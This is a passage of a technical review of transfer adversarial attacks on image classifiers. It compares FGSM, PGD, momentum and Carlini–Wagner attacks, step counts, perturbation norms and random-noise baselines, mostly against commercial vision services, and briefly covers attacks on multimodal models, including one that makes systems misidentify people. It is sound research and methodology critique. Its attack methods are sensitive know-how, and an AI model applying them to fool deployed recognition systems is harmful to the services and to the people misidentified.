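RCE(x, y) = CE(x, y) − (1/K) · Σ CE(x, k)

Written in terms of the logits, this is simply the average logit minus the correct label's logit. The attack therefore pushes the correct label down relative to all the others, without favouring whichever wrong label is closest. With ResNet-50 as the source, the results were:

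| Loss | Average rank on ResNet-50 | Success on DenseNet-121 | Average rank on DenseNet-121 | Success on Inception v3 | Average rank on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 390 | 76.5% | 14.8 | 34.6% | 5.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 75.4% | 34.2 | 34.8% | 7.5 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 75.8% | 72.1 | 36.8% | 13.4 |

All three losses fooled ResNet-50 on every image, so their success rate on the source is the same. The rank differs between the losses, and their order by rank is the same on both target networks. The paper's supplement reports the same order with DenseNet-121 as the source.

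The paper's broader claim that stronger attacks transfer better holds for the average rank of the correct label, but hardly for the success rate. On DenseNet-121, the average rank rose almost fivefold, while the success rate stayed within about a point. Because correctly classified images all have rank 1, the average for the misclassified images can be calculated. It was about 19 with the C&W loss and 95 with relative cross-entropy, so the stronger attack made the errors worse but caused about the same number of them. Still, success on the target models did not fall, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger attack on the source model always means more overfitting.

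### What remains of the overfitting account

The ratio αT/ε compares the total length of a pixel's steps with the budget, so a higher ratio leaves more room for reversals. The table compares one-step and plain iterative attacks from a single source model:

| Experiment | ε | α | T | αT/ε | Which transferred better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception networks, 2016 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | One step, in all 12 pairs |
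| Inception networks and a ResNet, 2017 | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 | One step, in 10 of 12 pairs |
| ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets, 2018 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 | Iterative, in 22 of 30 pairs |
| ResNet-50, 2022 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 5 | Iterative |
| VGG16 to HOG classifiers, 2026 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | One step, in all 28 tests |
| VGG16 to HOG classifiers, 2026 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | One step, in all 4 tests |

Unused perturbation budget could explain why one step transferred better in the first two rows and why transfer fell as steps increased in sweeps with α = ε/T. *Adapting Step-size* reported another such fall in 2023 and again took it as a sign that I-FGSM overfits easily, but this kind of sweep cannot establish overfitting on its own.

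The third row comes from Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, who noticed four years before the ResNet-50 experiment that their results contradicted the 2016 finding. They attacked two ResNets, two VGGs and two DenseNets, and counted successes on 5,000 images that all the networks they examined classified correctly. The iterative attack transferred better from every ResNet and DenseNet source to every target. From the VGGs, it transferred better only to the other VGG:

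| Source: VGG-13 | FGSM | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.8% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 13.8% | 11.7% |

Perturbation size alone cannot explain this table. The VGG-13 attack does not depend on the target, so every network in the column received equally large perturbations. Iteration raised success on VGG-16 by 32 points but lowered it on ResNet-18 by 9, so the extra steps must have made the perturbation more specific to VGG networks. This is close to what Kurakin and colleagues meant by overfitting, except that the perturbation fits a family of networks instead of one set of weights. Wu and colleagues conclude that which attack transfers better depends on how similar the source and target are.

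The last two rows of the table also come from a VGG source. Hsain and colleagues did not report L2 norms, so frequent reversals may have made the PGD perturbations smaller. But αT/ε is 2.5 or 5, so a small step size is a less convincing explanation here than in the 2016 and 2017 experiments.

Two other results fit the overfitting explanation and don't depend on unused budget. I-FGSM outperformed FGSM when Dong and colleagues attacked three source models at once, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues derived a difference in pixel interactions between attacks with equal L2 norms.

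The ResNet-50 experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that extra steps generally reduce transfer, at least over runs of about 20 steps, but it doesn't rule out overfitting to other source networks. A VGG source would have been a harder test, because Wu and colleagues found that iterating on VGG hurt transfer to other families even with large steps.

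## Commercial image-recognition services, 2022: the norm that predicts transfer

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial examples made on ResNet and VGG models against four commercial services. FGSM caused more errors than PGD with either kind of source model. But random noise caused about as many errors as FGSM, so ordinary damage to the image may explain much of the measured transfer.

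### 180 settings against unknown targets

The services were Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud) and Baidu Cloud. A user sends an image and receives a list of labels, each with a confidence score. An outside attacker does not know the architecture or training data.

For the main task, the researchers took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. They made source models from ResNets of three depths, VGG-16 and Inception v3, and varied how they trained the ResNets. Some started from weights trained on all of ImageNet, and some were also trained on distorted or adversarial images. Combining the source models with nine attacks gave 180 settings, and applying each to the 200 photographs gave 36,000 altered images. A second task used 200 portraits, which three of the services labelled as male or female.

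The perturbation budget was 0.1 of the full range, or 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Mao and colleagues admit that some of the noise is visible at this size and call the experiment a "stress test". PGD took 10 steps without a random start, so it was the same attack as I-FGSM. They judged that the iterative attacks had run long enough because all of them reached the L∞ limit, but this check is weak because a single pixel at the limit is enough to pass it.

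### When a service returns several labels

AWS labelled one photograph of a baseball as "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). Top-1 scoring would count this as an error, although every label is reasonable. The services also use their own vocabularies, so they may label an image "gun" or "knife" when it is labelled "weapon" in ImageNet.

Mao and colleagues read each service's responses to the clean images and listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with confidence scores below 50% for Google and AWS and below 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. An altered image counts as misclassified if none of the remaining labels is acceptable. The misclassification rate is a target error rate, the share of all altered images that are misclassified.

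This rule can miss real errors. In Mao and colleagues' slides, the acceptable labels for "engine" include "van" and "race car", so an attack that made a service label an engine as a race car would not count. The rule can also count an attack as successful when it produces no wrong label. If Google's score for "baseball" falls from 55% to 45% and no other acceptable label passes 50%, the image counts as misclassified. Noise that only lowers a service's confidence could have this effect.

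The researchers also report a matching rate, the share of altered images for which the service returns the label the source model gave. An image can match without being misclassified, because the service's list of labels may also include the correct one.

### How much each attack adds

The researchers used linear regression to separate the effects of the service, the source model and the attack:

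misclassification rate = service term + source terms + attack term + error

For the ResNet sources they had 648 observations, each of them the rate for one setting on one service. The attack term is the difference from a baseline attack, the universal adversarial perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every image. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Attack | ResNet sources | VGG sources |
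|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +7.3 | +20.2 |
| One-step least-likely class | +7.8 | +15.8 |
| FGSM after a random step | 0.0 | +7.5 |
| PGD | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Iterative least-likely class | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| DeepFool | −5.0 | −2.1 |

The standard errors are about 0.5 points for the ResNets and 1.9 for the VGGs. PGD on a ResNet therefore did no better than one fixed pattern that ignores the image's content. FGSM beat PGD by 7 points with ResNet sources and by about 15 with VGG sources. It also led on portraits, with +9.2 points for women and +7.0 for men, compared with +5.6 and +4.7 for PGD.

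The two least-likely-class attacks provide a comparison that the 2016 Inception experiment lacked. With ResNet sources, the one-step version transferred as well as FGSM, and the iterative version transferred as badly as PGD. Aiming for an unlikely label therefore barely reduced transfer here, and the gap between the two versions came from the number of steps or from something that changes with it, such as perturbation size.

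The misclassification rate depended more on the target service than on the attack. Averaged over all ResNet settings, the rate was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Aliyun. The service alone explained 64.5% of the variance in the rates. Adding the attack to a regression that already included the service and the source model's training raised the explained variance from 65.6% to 89.9%, while adding the ResNet's depth left it unchanged.

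Mao and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer less well when they use too much information about the source model, and that the most transferable information is probably the gradient at the clean image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues later made a similar argument about directions found close to the original image.

The attack that takes a random step before FGSM seems to support them, because it transferred much less well than FGSM even though it also takes only one gradient step. That step starts from a noisy image, but the attack also makes a smaller perturbation. If it divides the budget equally between the two steps, they cancel on about half of the pixels and add up to ε on the rest, so the L2 norm is about 71% of FGSM's.

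The matching rates fit their interpretation less well. With ResNet sources, FGSM raised the matching rate by 2.1 points over the baseline attack and PGD raised it by 2.0, so the two attacks transferred the source model's specific mistakes about equally often. FGSM's additional errors were mostly of other kinds, as general damage to the image would produce.

### L2 and L∞ as predictors

The researchers' own analysis of perturbation size points the same way. Misclassification had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the L2 norm of the perturbation, but of at most 0.41 with the L∞ norm. Even the 0.41 is largely indirect, because the two norms had a correlation of 0.51 with each other. To remove the overlap, Mao and colleagues calculated, with all three quantities scaled to the same spread,

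r(L∞, errors) − r(L∞, L2) · r(L2, errors)

where r is the correlation between two quantities. The result was between −0.04 and −0.07 on the four services, so the L∞ norm added almost nothing to what the L2 norm already predicted.

Many pixels reverse direction during an iterative attack, so PGD's final perturbation has a smaller L2 norm than FGSM's at the same budget. This difference in norm predicts that FGSM will cause more errors than PGD, and the prediction does not require the gradient at the clean image to play any special role.

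The perturbation budget may still matter. Most of the attacks had the same L∞ limit and reached it, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of changing that limit. Doubling ε would roughly double FGSM's L2 norm, and the L2 norm is correlated with transfer. That correlation may be higher than it would be among attacks of similar strength, because the comparison includes DeepFool and two other algorithms that look for the smallest change that fools the source. Stopping at that change would probably make them transfer poorly, apart from any effect of their small L2 norm.

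The L2 norm was less closely related to transfer in a test with a narrower range of perturbation sizes. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran PGD and 23 newer attacks, one of them in two versions, against Google Cloud Vision. They used ResNet-50 as the source, a budget of 16 and 100 images per attack. They also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the L2 norm rises. Its correlation with success on Google, calculated from their tables, is −0.62, but only −0.35 without the five attacks that train a separate network to generate perturbations. Sampling error of about 5 points in each success rate explains some of the weakness. But MI-FGSM had one of the largest perturbations and succeeded only 61% of the time, while an attack with a modified ResNet-50 reached 79% with a smaller perturbation. The L2 norm is a useful predictor when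 perturbations differ greatly in size, but a poor one for choosing between attacks that nearly fill the budget.

Chen and colleagues had already recommended in 2021 that researchers measure the strength of an attack by both norms.

### Random signs at the same budget

To test whether a larger L2 norm causes more transfer, Mao and colleagues changed every pixel value by 0.1 of the full range, choosing at random whether to add or subtract. This gives the largest L2 norm the budget allows. For each photograph they tried up to 1,000 random patterns, without using gradients, and stopped when one fooled the source model.

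Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. In the table, the rates for PGD and FGSM are calculated from the regression coefficients and averaged over the source models, on the assumption that the effects of the attack and the service are additive.

| Service | PGD, ResNet | FGSM, ResNet | PGD, VGG | FGSM, VGG | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
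| Google | 23% | 30% | 24% | 39% | 39.1% |
| AWS | 7% | 14% | 8% | 23% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 7% | 14% | 9% | 25% | 25.4% |
| Baidu | 19% | 26% | 21% | 37% | 36.7% |
| Average | 14% | 21% | 16% | 31% | 29.4% |

Random-sign noise caused more errors on every service than FGSM or PGD did with a ResNet source. FGSM with a VGG source roughly matched the noise on three services and was clearly better only on AWS. FGSM and the noise both change nearly every pixel by the full ε, so they differ only in which pixels they brighten or darken. The source model's gradient improved that choice very little here. FGSM's lead over PGD is therefore weak evidence about the gradient at the clean image, because FGSM may lead only because it adds more noise.

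The noise rate is high but not implausible, since Gaussian noise of comparable size also caused many errors in the test by Liu and colleagues. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran had already deceived a commercial service with noise in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017). They used impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and affecting 14.25% of an image on average was enough. That is a much larger disturbance, with a root-mean-square change of at least 48 if black and white are equally likely. After they applied a noise filter, the service gave mostly the same labels as for the original images.

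### What selection does to the comparison

The random patterns were not completely independent of the source model, because the search stopped at the first pattern that fooled that model. This could have raised the noise rate.

One is that a successful pattern may happen to follow the source's gradient. The effect should be tiny. Suppose that the loss is linear near the image and the gradient g has N entries that follow a bell curve. The expected rises in the loss are then roughly:

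Best of 1,000 random patterns: 3.2 · ε‖g‖₂

FGSM: 0.8√N · ε‖g‖₂

The photographs measured 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, so N is 786,432 and FGSM's factor is about 700. The best random pattern would therefore produce less than half a percent of FGSM's rise. Real gradients are less regular than this, but the gap would still be very large.

The selection of photographs could matter much more. The reported noise rates may leave out photographs on which all 1,000 patterns failed, whereas the rates for FGSM and PGD cover every photograph. If so, the noise rates are conditional transfer rates, measured only on the photographs that the source model misclassifies most easily. Mao and colleagues found that photographs the source misclassifies even when clean tend to give better transfer, so the noise rates would be too high for a fair comparison.

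A cleaner baseline would apply one random pattern to each photograph, with no selection, and send all the altered photographs to the service. Researchers would also need to send the unaltered photographs, because the services misclassify some of those too.

The noise baseline has to be measured at every budget, since errors from noise also rise with ε. In an invented example, an attack causes error rates of 12% at ε = 8 and 35% at ε = 24, while noise causes 2% and 27%. Apparent transfer nearly triples at the larger budget, but the attack's lead over noise falls from 10 percentage points to 8. Without the noise rates, a curve of transfer against ε cannot show whether the gradient became more useful or the image became harder to recognise.

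Random noise is already a standard check in tests of defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns of the correct norm on each example, to confirm that noise succeeds less often than a white-box attack. That check needs many patterns because its purpose is to find any pattern that works. A baseline for transfer should use a single unselected pattern, since the attacker also sends only one image.

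To separate the effects of the two norms, researchers could change a random fraction q of the pixel values by ±ε. The L∞ norm would stay at ε while the L2 norm, ε√(qN), grew with q. Mao and colleagues tested only q = 1, so their noise experiment shows that a dense perturbation computed without gradients can cause many errors, but not how quickly errors rise with the L2 norm.

### Limits of the 2022 results

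All 36,000 altered images came from the same 200 photographs in ten classes. The small standard errors measure how consistent the attacks were across settings and do not reduce the uncertainty about other photographs. The label lists were made by hand, and other researchers might have judged some labels differently, although the same lists applied to every attack. Companies retrain and replace their models, so the rates describe the services as they were at the time. Mao and colleagues warn that their results on attacks hold only for the settings they chose. They tested only one perturbation budget and one PGD step count, so they could not show how FGSM's lead changes with either.

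### Later tests on commercial systems

Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 55% for PGD on Google Cloud Vision, more than twice the rate calculated above from Mao and colleagues' regression, although their perturbation budget was smaller. The counting rules probably explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever it changes the service's top label for an image, so a change from "baseball" to "sports" would count. The Google results in the 2026 journal version of their study do not include random noise, so they don't show how many labels would have changed under noise made without gradients.

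Three untargeted tests from 2025 compare attacks on commercial services without varying the perturbation budget or the number of steps. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) is the most informative because it reports accuracy on unperturbed images. MI-FGSM cut accuracy from 81.3% to 44.8% on Alibaba's service and from 47.0% to 24.7% on Tencent's. Tencent's error rate under attack was 20 percentage points higher than Alibaba's, but both services lost slightly less than half of their correct answers.

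The other two used few images. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports success rates of 76% to 86% on Baidu with 50 images that were classified correctly before the attack, so the best and worst attacks differ by five images. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests 60 images and reports a lead of at least 5% over other attacks, which is a difference of about three images. It scores Baidu's answers by both the top label and the top five labels.

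Newer work has moved to systems that describe images in words, and to targeted attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) attacked models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a perturbation budget of 16 and 300 momentum steps. An attack succeeded if another model rated the description of the altered image as similar enough to that of a chosen target image.

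*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) varied the perturbation budget (ε) and the number of steps in an attack meant to make multimodal systems mistake one person for another. Targeted success was close to zero on all models at ε = 4 and much higher at ε = 16. Increasing the number of steps beyond 10,000 brought only small gains. General damage to the image is unlikely to explain the rise in targeted success at the larger budget, because Liu and colleagues concluded that Gaussian noise could not produce a chosen wrong label.

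## Runs of 50 to 500 steps: plateau, peak or decline

Most of the untargeted attacks described so far stopped after 10 or 20 steps. In longer runs, success on the target model may keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall, depending on the attack and the target's defences.

Researchers plot transfer against step count in two ways. Dong and colleagues ran a separate attack for each point, with smaller steps as the number of steps grew. The other way is to run one long attack with a fixed step size and test the image on the target model along the way. If success falls late in such a run, smaller steps cannot be the reason, so the fall is better evidence of overfitting to the source model than a fall across separate attacks.

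### One attack, two curves

The 2021 paper *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* studied an attack that combined momentum with random resizing and gradient smoothing. The researchers made examples on Inception v3 with ε = 16, running 50 steps at each of ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16 and keeping the step size fixed within each run. They tested the images on three undefended networks and three adversarially trained ones.

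On the undefended networks, success was 6.9% higher after 50 steps than after ten, averaged over the step sizes. Some of this gain probably comes from using more of the perturbation budget. With α = 1.6, a pixel needs at least ten steps to reach the limit, so clipping has no effect until the eleventh. After that, the amount clipped grew and then settled into a fixed pattern, which the researchers interpret as a balance between the gradient steps and the clipping. With α = 16, a pixel can reach the limit in one step, so later steps have less unused budget to fill.

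On the adversarially trained networks, success first rose and then fell. Both groups of networks received the same images, so the difference must come from the targets. When the image moves from xₜ to xₜ₊₁, a target's loss changes by roughly

∇J_target(xₜ) · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

The attack chooses the movement from the source model's gradients alone. One movement can therefore raise one target's loss and lower another's.

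In a hypothetical example, some pixel changes raise the loss of both targets equally, and the attack finishes making these by step 10. After that, it keeps adding other changes that raise the undefended target's loss but lower the defended target's.

| Step | Shared changes, effect on each target | Other changes, undefended target | Other changes, defended target | Total, undefended | Total, defended |
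|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | +8 | +2 | −2 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | +8 | +5 | −5 | 13 | 3 |

The undefended target's loss rises throughout, while the defended target's loss peaks at step 10 and falls back.

The researchers give a similar explanation. They believe that the later steps overfit and that the source model's loss surface resembles those of the undefended networks more than those of the defended ones, though they did not measure the resemblance.

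They also found that larger steps worked better on the undefended networks and smaller steps on the defended ones. This could be the same effect, since larger steps may carry the image past the defended networks' peak sooner. Comparing step 200 at α = 1.6 with step 20 at α = 16 could test this, because the steps add up to 320 in both runs. The researchers extended runs at both step sizes to 200 steps but do not discuss this comparison.

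Setting a random tenth of the pixel values to zero before computing each gradient removed the decline. With this change, the attack's success on the defended networks was 15.5% higher after 200 steps than after ten. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the combination of attack and target, and a defended target does not always produce a peak.

The paper's main comparison of the two versions also shows why step counts need to match. The new version ran for 50 steps and the old one for 10, both with α = 1.6. With Inception v3 as the source, the new version led by an average of 14.3 points on the three undefended networks. If the extra steps alone added about 6.9 points, they would account for nearly half of that lead.

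### Momentum attacks level off first

Zhao and colleagues plotted success against step count for 18 iterative attacks, which they sorted into four types. They tested each attack with only its main technique, so attacks that alter the input image, for example, did not also use momentum.

| Type of attack | Main technique | Behaviour after ten steps | Steps in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
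| Gradient stabilisation | Momentum and its variants | Level, sometimes declining | 10 |
| Input augmentation | Gradients from altered copies of the image | Not yet converged | 50 |
| Feature disruption | Changing the output of a middle layer | Not yet converged | 50 |
| Source refinement | Altering or retraining the source model | Not yet converged | 50 |

Momentum attacks levelled off within ten steps and sometimes declined after that. The other three types needed more steps to converge, so the researchers ran them for 50. A fifth type trains a network to generate the perturbation in one pass, so it has no step count to vary.

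The momentum curves had the same shape with each of four source models. They also declined on a vision transformer and on PubDef, a network trained to resist examples transferred from 24 public models. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), plotted the curves up to 100 steps and advised stopping momentum attacks early.

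This may help explain the 2021 result, because that attack combined momentum with random resizing, a form of input augmentation. Its transfer to undefended networks kept improving after ten steps, as with other augmentation attacks, while its transfer to defended networks rose and then fell, more like that of a momentum attack.

Zhao and colleagues used five altered copies of the image per step in every augmentation attack, so a run uses 50 copies in 10 steps and 250 in 50 steps. If the copies vary at random, a longer run averages over more of them, which may be why these attacks take longer to converge.

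A momentum attack settles sooner because each new gradient has less influence on the running sum than the one before. With μ = 1, all past gradients count equally, so the fiftieth contributes about 2% of the total weight. But by then, 40 of the 50 gradients come from after the tenth step, when the image usually already fools the source model. MI-FGSM normalises each gradient, so these later ones get full weight even if they were very small before normalisation. If they are more specific to the source model, they could gradually push some pixels in directions that transfer less well. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

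In the 2017 test with eight source models, MI-FGSM was still improving slightly at 20 steps. The additional source models may have delayed the decline. That test also used smaller steps as the number of steps grew, so the two sets of curves are not directly comparable.

Run length also affects how momentum attacks compare with one another. NI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the running sum of past gradients. It beat MI-FGSM only at the beginning of the run. A third version, which looks ahead along the latest gradient alone, did better than both. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of past gradients used to look ahead from 1 to 100, and transfer fell as the number grew. A ten-step test could show a lead for NI-FGSM that would disappear in a longer run.

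Results from different studies cannot be combined into a single iteration curve. Zhao and colleagues report a 55.8% success rate for MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, with ε = 16 and ten steps. Wang and colleagues report 37.4% in their 2026 benchmark for the same attack, architectures, budget and step count. The studies used different images and image sizes, and perhaps different trained weights. The 18-point gap is larger than many of the effects researchers attribute to step count.

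### When to stop

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, recommends running an attack until its success rate levels off. It argues that a real attacker has no reason to stop at a fixed number of steps if more would help. It also notes that published tests of step count stopped at about 30, and that studies with longer runs did not report results step by step.

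The paper's main evidence for longer runs comes from targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Eleven attacks ran against DenseNet-201 for 100 steps, instead of the 40 usual for targeted attacks, and most improved. The success rate of one that combines momentum with random resizing rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Targeted attacks may have much more left to gain after the first ten steps than untargeted attacks do, so the 100-step result is weak support for longer untargeted runs.

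An untargeted test in the same paper gave a different result. A strong momentum-based attack reached its highest success rate on an adversarially trained Inception v3 at around ten steps, while the loss on the source models kept rising throughout the run. The researchers tested the image after each step of a single run, so the step size was not shrinking. Overshooting, which Tao and colleagues blamed for poor transfer, is also unlikely to explain the early peak, because it should have reduced the source loss. The result fits the overfitting explanation, but the test covered only one attack on one defended target.

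Suya and colleagues conclude that an attacker should not use the source models to decide when to stop. Success on the source models reached 100% almost immediately, long before success on the target stopped rising. The source loss was no better a guide, because it kept improving after success on the target had levelled off in a targeted run, and kept rising after success on the target had peaked in the untargeted run.

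An attacker could instead set aside another network and stop when success on that network peaks. The 2021 curves suggest that the choice of network would matter, because an attacker guided by an undefended network might continue well past the peak on a defended target. Researchers face a related problem when they choose the best step using the same target and images on which they report success. Some of that step's apparent advantage will be luck, and a real attacker could not have chosen it this way.

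If an attack's transfer rate does not decline with more steps, the choice of when to stop matters less. Tao and colleagues call this property stability, and report that their decaying step sizes improve it even in attacks that smooth the gradient or rescale the image. They also tested VGG-16 and a vision transformer as source models.

Ten steps remain common for untargeted attacks, despite the recommendation to run until success levels off. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Ten steps may suit momentum attacks on defended networks, but stopping there can understate the success of attacks that converge more slowly. The benchmark reduces this problem by building most other types of attack on MI-FGSM, which uses momentum.

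The cutoff may also affect the benchmark's conclusion that optimisers which converge faster produce examples that transfer better. If every run stops at ten steps, a fast optimiser has an advantage even if a slower one would eventually reach the same success rate. Longer runs would show whether the faster optimisers also reach a higher final success rate.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports that gains from its attack levelled off at around ten steps, so it kept that number to save computation. This is a better reason for choosing ten steps than convention, but it applies only to that attack and the targets tested.

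Attacks also differ in how much computation each step takes. One that averages gradients over five copies of the image needs about five times as much per step as plain I-FGSM. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of equal step counts. In their targeted test, one attack did slightly worse than another when both ran for 100 steps, but better when both ran for the same amount of time, because it was nearly twice as fast.

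*StyleAT* (2026) reports that longer runs did not reduce transfer in a face recognition experiment. The researchers turned off a rule that stopped the attack once it had fooled the source model, then ran the attack for fixed numbers of iterations, starting from 20. They measured transfer as success on each other model divided by success on the source model, averaged across the other models. The result is evidence against the idea that a stronger attack on the source always transfers less well, but it may not apply to small pixel changes under an L∞ limit because the paper concerns semantic attacks.

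### Is the peak real?

A curve can appear to peak because of sampling error alone. One example is the targeted sweep by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They tested 100 image pairs on each of six target models, for a total of 600 trials at each step count. The success counts and standard errors below are calculated from the paper's averages.

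| Steps | Successes out of 600 | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 417 | 69.5% | 1.9 points |
| 300 | 513 | 85.5% | 1.4 points |
| 400 | 495 | 82.5% | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 507 | 84.5% | 1.5 points |

The standard error estimates how much a success rate would typically vary if researchers repeated the test with new images. For a success rate p over n independent trials it is

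√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 300 steps this gives √(0.855 × 0.145 / 600), or about 1.4 percentage points.

The rise of 16 points from 100 to 300 steps is far too large to be chance. The fall of 3 points from 300 to 400 is much less certain. Treating the two rates as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√(1.4² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.1 points

The fall is only about 1.4 standard errors, and a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The success rate recovers by 2 points at 500 steps. If the true rate were the same at 300, 400 and 500 steps, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 2.5 points on average. The observed difference is 3 points, so the apparent peak at 300 may be chance. Jia and colleagues conclude only that steps beyond 300 do not consistently help, and they keep 300 partly because it takes less computation.

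That calculation treats the two success rates as coming from different images, but Jia and colleagues used the same pairs at every step count. An easy pair will probably succeed at both 300 and 400 steps, and a hard one will probably fail at both. Such pairs reveal nothing about which step count is better. A paired test ignores them and looks only at the trials whose outcome changed. Let b be the number of trials that succeeded at 300 steps and failed at 400, and c the number that did the reverse. McNemar's test, a standard method for such data, uses

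z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value above about 2 would be unusual if the two step counts were equally good. The totals give b − c = 513 − 495 = 18, but not b and c separately. If 40 trials changed outcome, 29 in one direction and 11 in the other, z would be 2.8 and the fall would be fairly convincing. If 120 changed, 69 in one direction and 51 in the other, z would be only 1.6. z drops below the threshold when more than about 84 of the 600 trials changed outcome. A researcher with the individual results could calculate z without running more attacks.

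The 600 trials are also not fully independent, because each image pair appears six times, once for each target model. If every pair fooled either all six models or none, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error at 300 steps would be 3.5 points instead of 1.4. The true standard error is probably between the two. A suitable paired test would count how many of the six models each pair fooled at 300 steps, subtract the number it fooled at 400, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the 100 differences.

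Success fell on all six target models between 300 and 400 steps, but this is probably weaker evidence of a decline than six independent falls would be. Six independent falls would have a 1 in 64 chance of occurring if success on each model were equally likely to rise or fall. But the models presumably received the same altered images, so a few images that happened to turn out worse at 400 steps could have lowered success on all six.

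Repeating an attack on the same images shows how much the attack itself varies, but a different set of images could still give another success rate. Zhao and colleagues ran each of their 23 attacks five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen gave identical results every time because they involve no randomness, and the standard deviations for the other seven were at most 1.3 points. The standard error from the choice of images is up to 1.6 points with 1,000 images and up to 0.7 points with the 5,000 in their main results. To detect a one-point decline from a success rate of about 85% without pairing results by image, researchers would need nearly 10,000 independent trials at each step count.

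## Measuring the perturbation size needed instead of fixing it

Most of the comparisons so far fixed the perturbation budget in advance, usually at 16. They show which attack transfers better at that budget, but not whether the same attack would do better at 8 or 30. Two experiments varied the size instead. In one, the researchers made very large perturbations and then reduced them to many different sizes. In the other, they kept only the direction of a perturbation and searched along it for the size at which the target model misclassified the image.

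### Strong attacks, clipped afterwards

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that attacks change images by very different amounts. On one sample image, a contrast-reduction attack made a mean squared change about 8,000 times as large as that of DeepFool, which stops soon after it fools the source model. No short list of perturbation limits suits both attacks, so they ran each attack at high strength, let it finish, and clipped the result to L∞ limits from 0 to 150 in steps of 5. They then rounded every pixel to a whole number, as an ordinary image file requires.

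The experiments used the ImageNet classifiers VGG16, VGG19, Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and Xception, which is a relative of Inception. The two VGGs combined and the three Inception-type networks combined served as two more sources of adversarial examples. All five networks classified each of the 496 photographs correctly with at least 98% confidence, so undirected damage to the images was less likely to cause errors.

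FGSM ran with ε = 100, and I-FGSM took 100 steps of size 1 with no clipping between steps. The third attack, Carlini–Wagner, searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that makes a wrong label's logit exceed the correct one's by a margin κ. With κ = 0, it stops just past the source model's boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the attack, reports that transfer rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. *TREND* (2020) also found that a higher κ improved transfer, but it increased the perturbation's L2 and L∞ norms. Petrov and Hospedales set κ to 50. Before clipping, all three attacks cut the source model's accuracy to about 2% or less.

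The table gives the average share of images misclassified, using the strongest source overall for each attack:

| L∞ limit | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, from both VGGs | 49% | 63% | 71% | 77% | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| I-FGSM, from VGG19 | 48% | 70% | 81% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Carlini–Wagner, from VGG19 | 48% | 62% | 71% | 77% | 81% | 85% | 88% |

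FGSM is one point ahead of I-FGSM at a limit of 10, ten points behind at 30 and one point ahead again at 70. With 496 images, a one-point difference could easily be chance, so the two attacks are best treated as level at 10 and 70. A researcher who tested only one limit would therefore call the attacks equal if it was 10 and I-FGSM clearly better if it was 30. Carlini–Wagner stays within two points of FGSM throughout.

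These averages overstate transfer because they include the source model. They also include the other VGG, which was a source for FGSM but not for I-FGSM. In Wu and colleagues' tests, iterating on a VGG helped only against the other VGG, so part of I-FGSM's lead may come from VGG16 alone.

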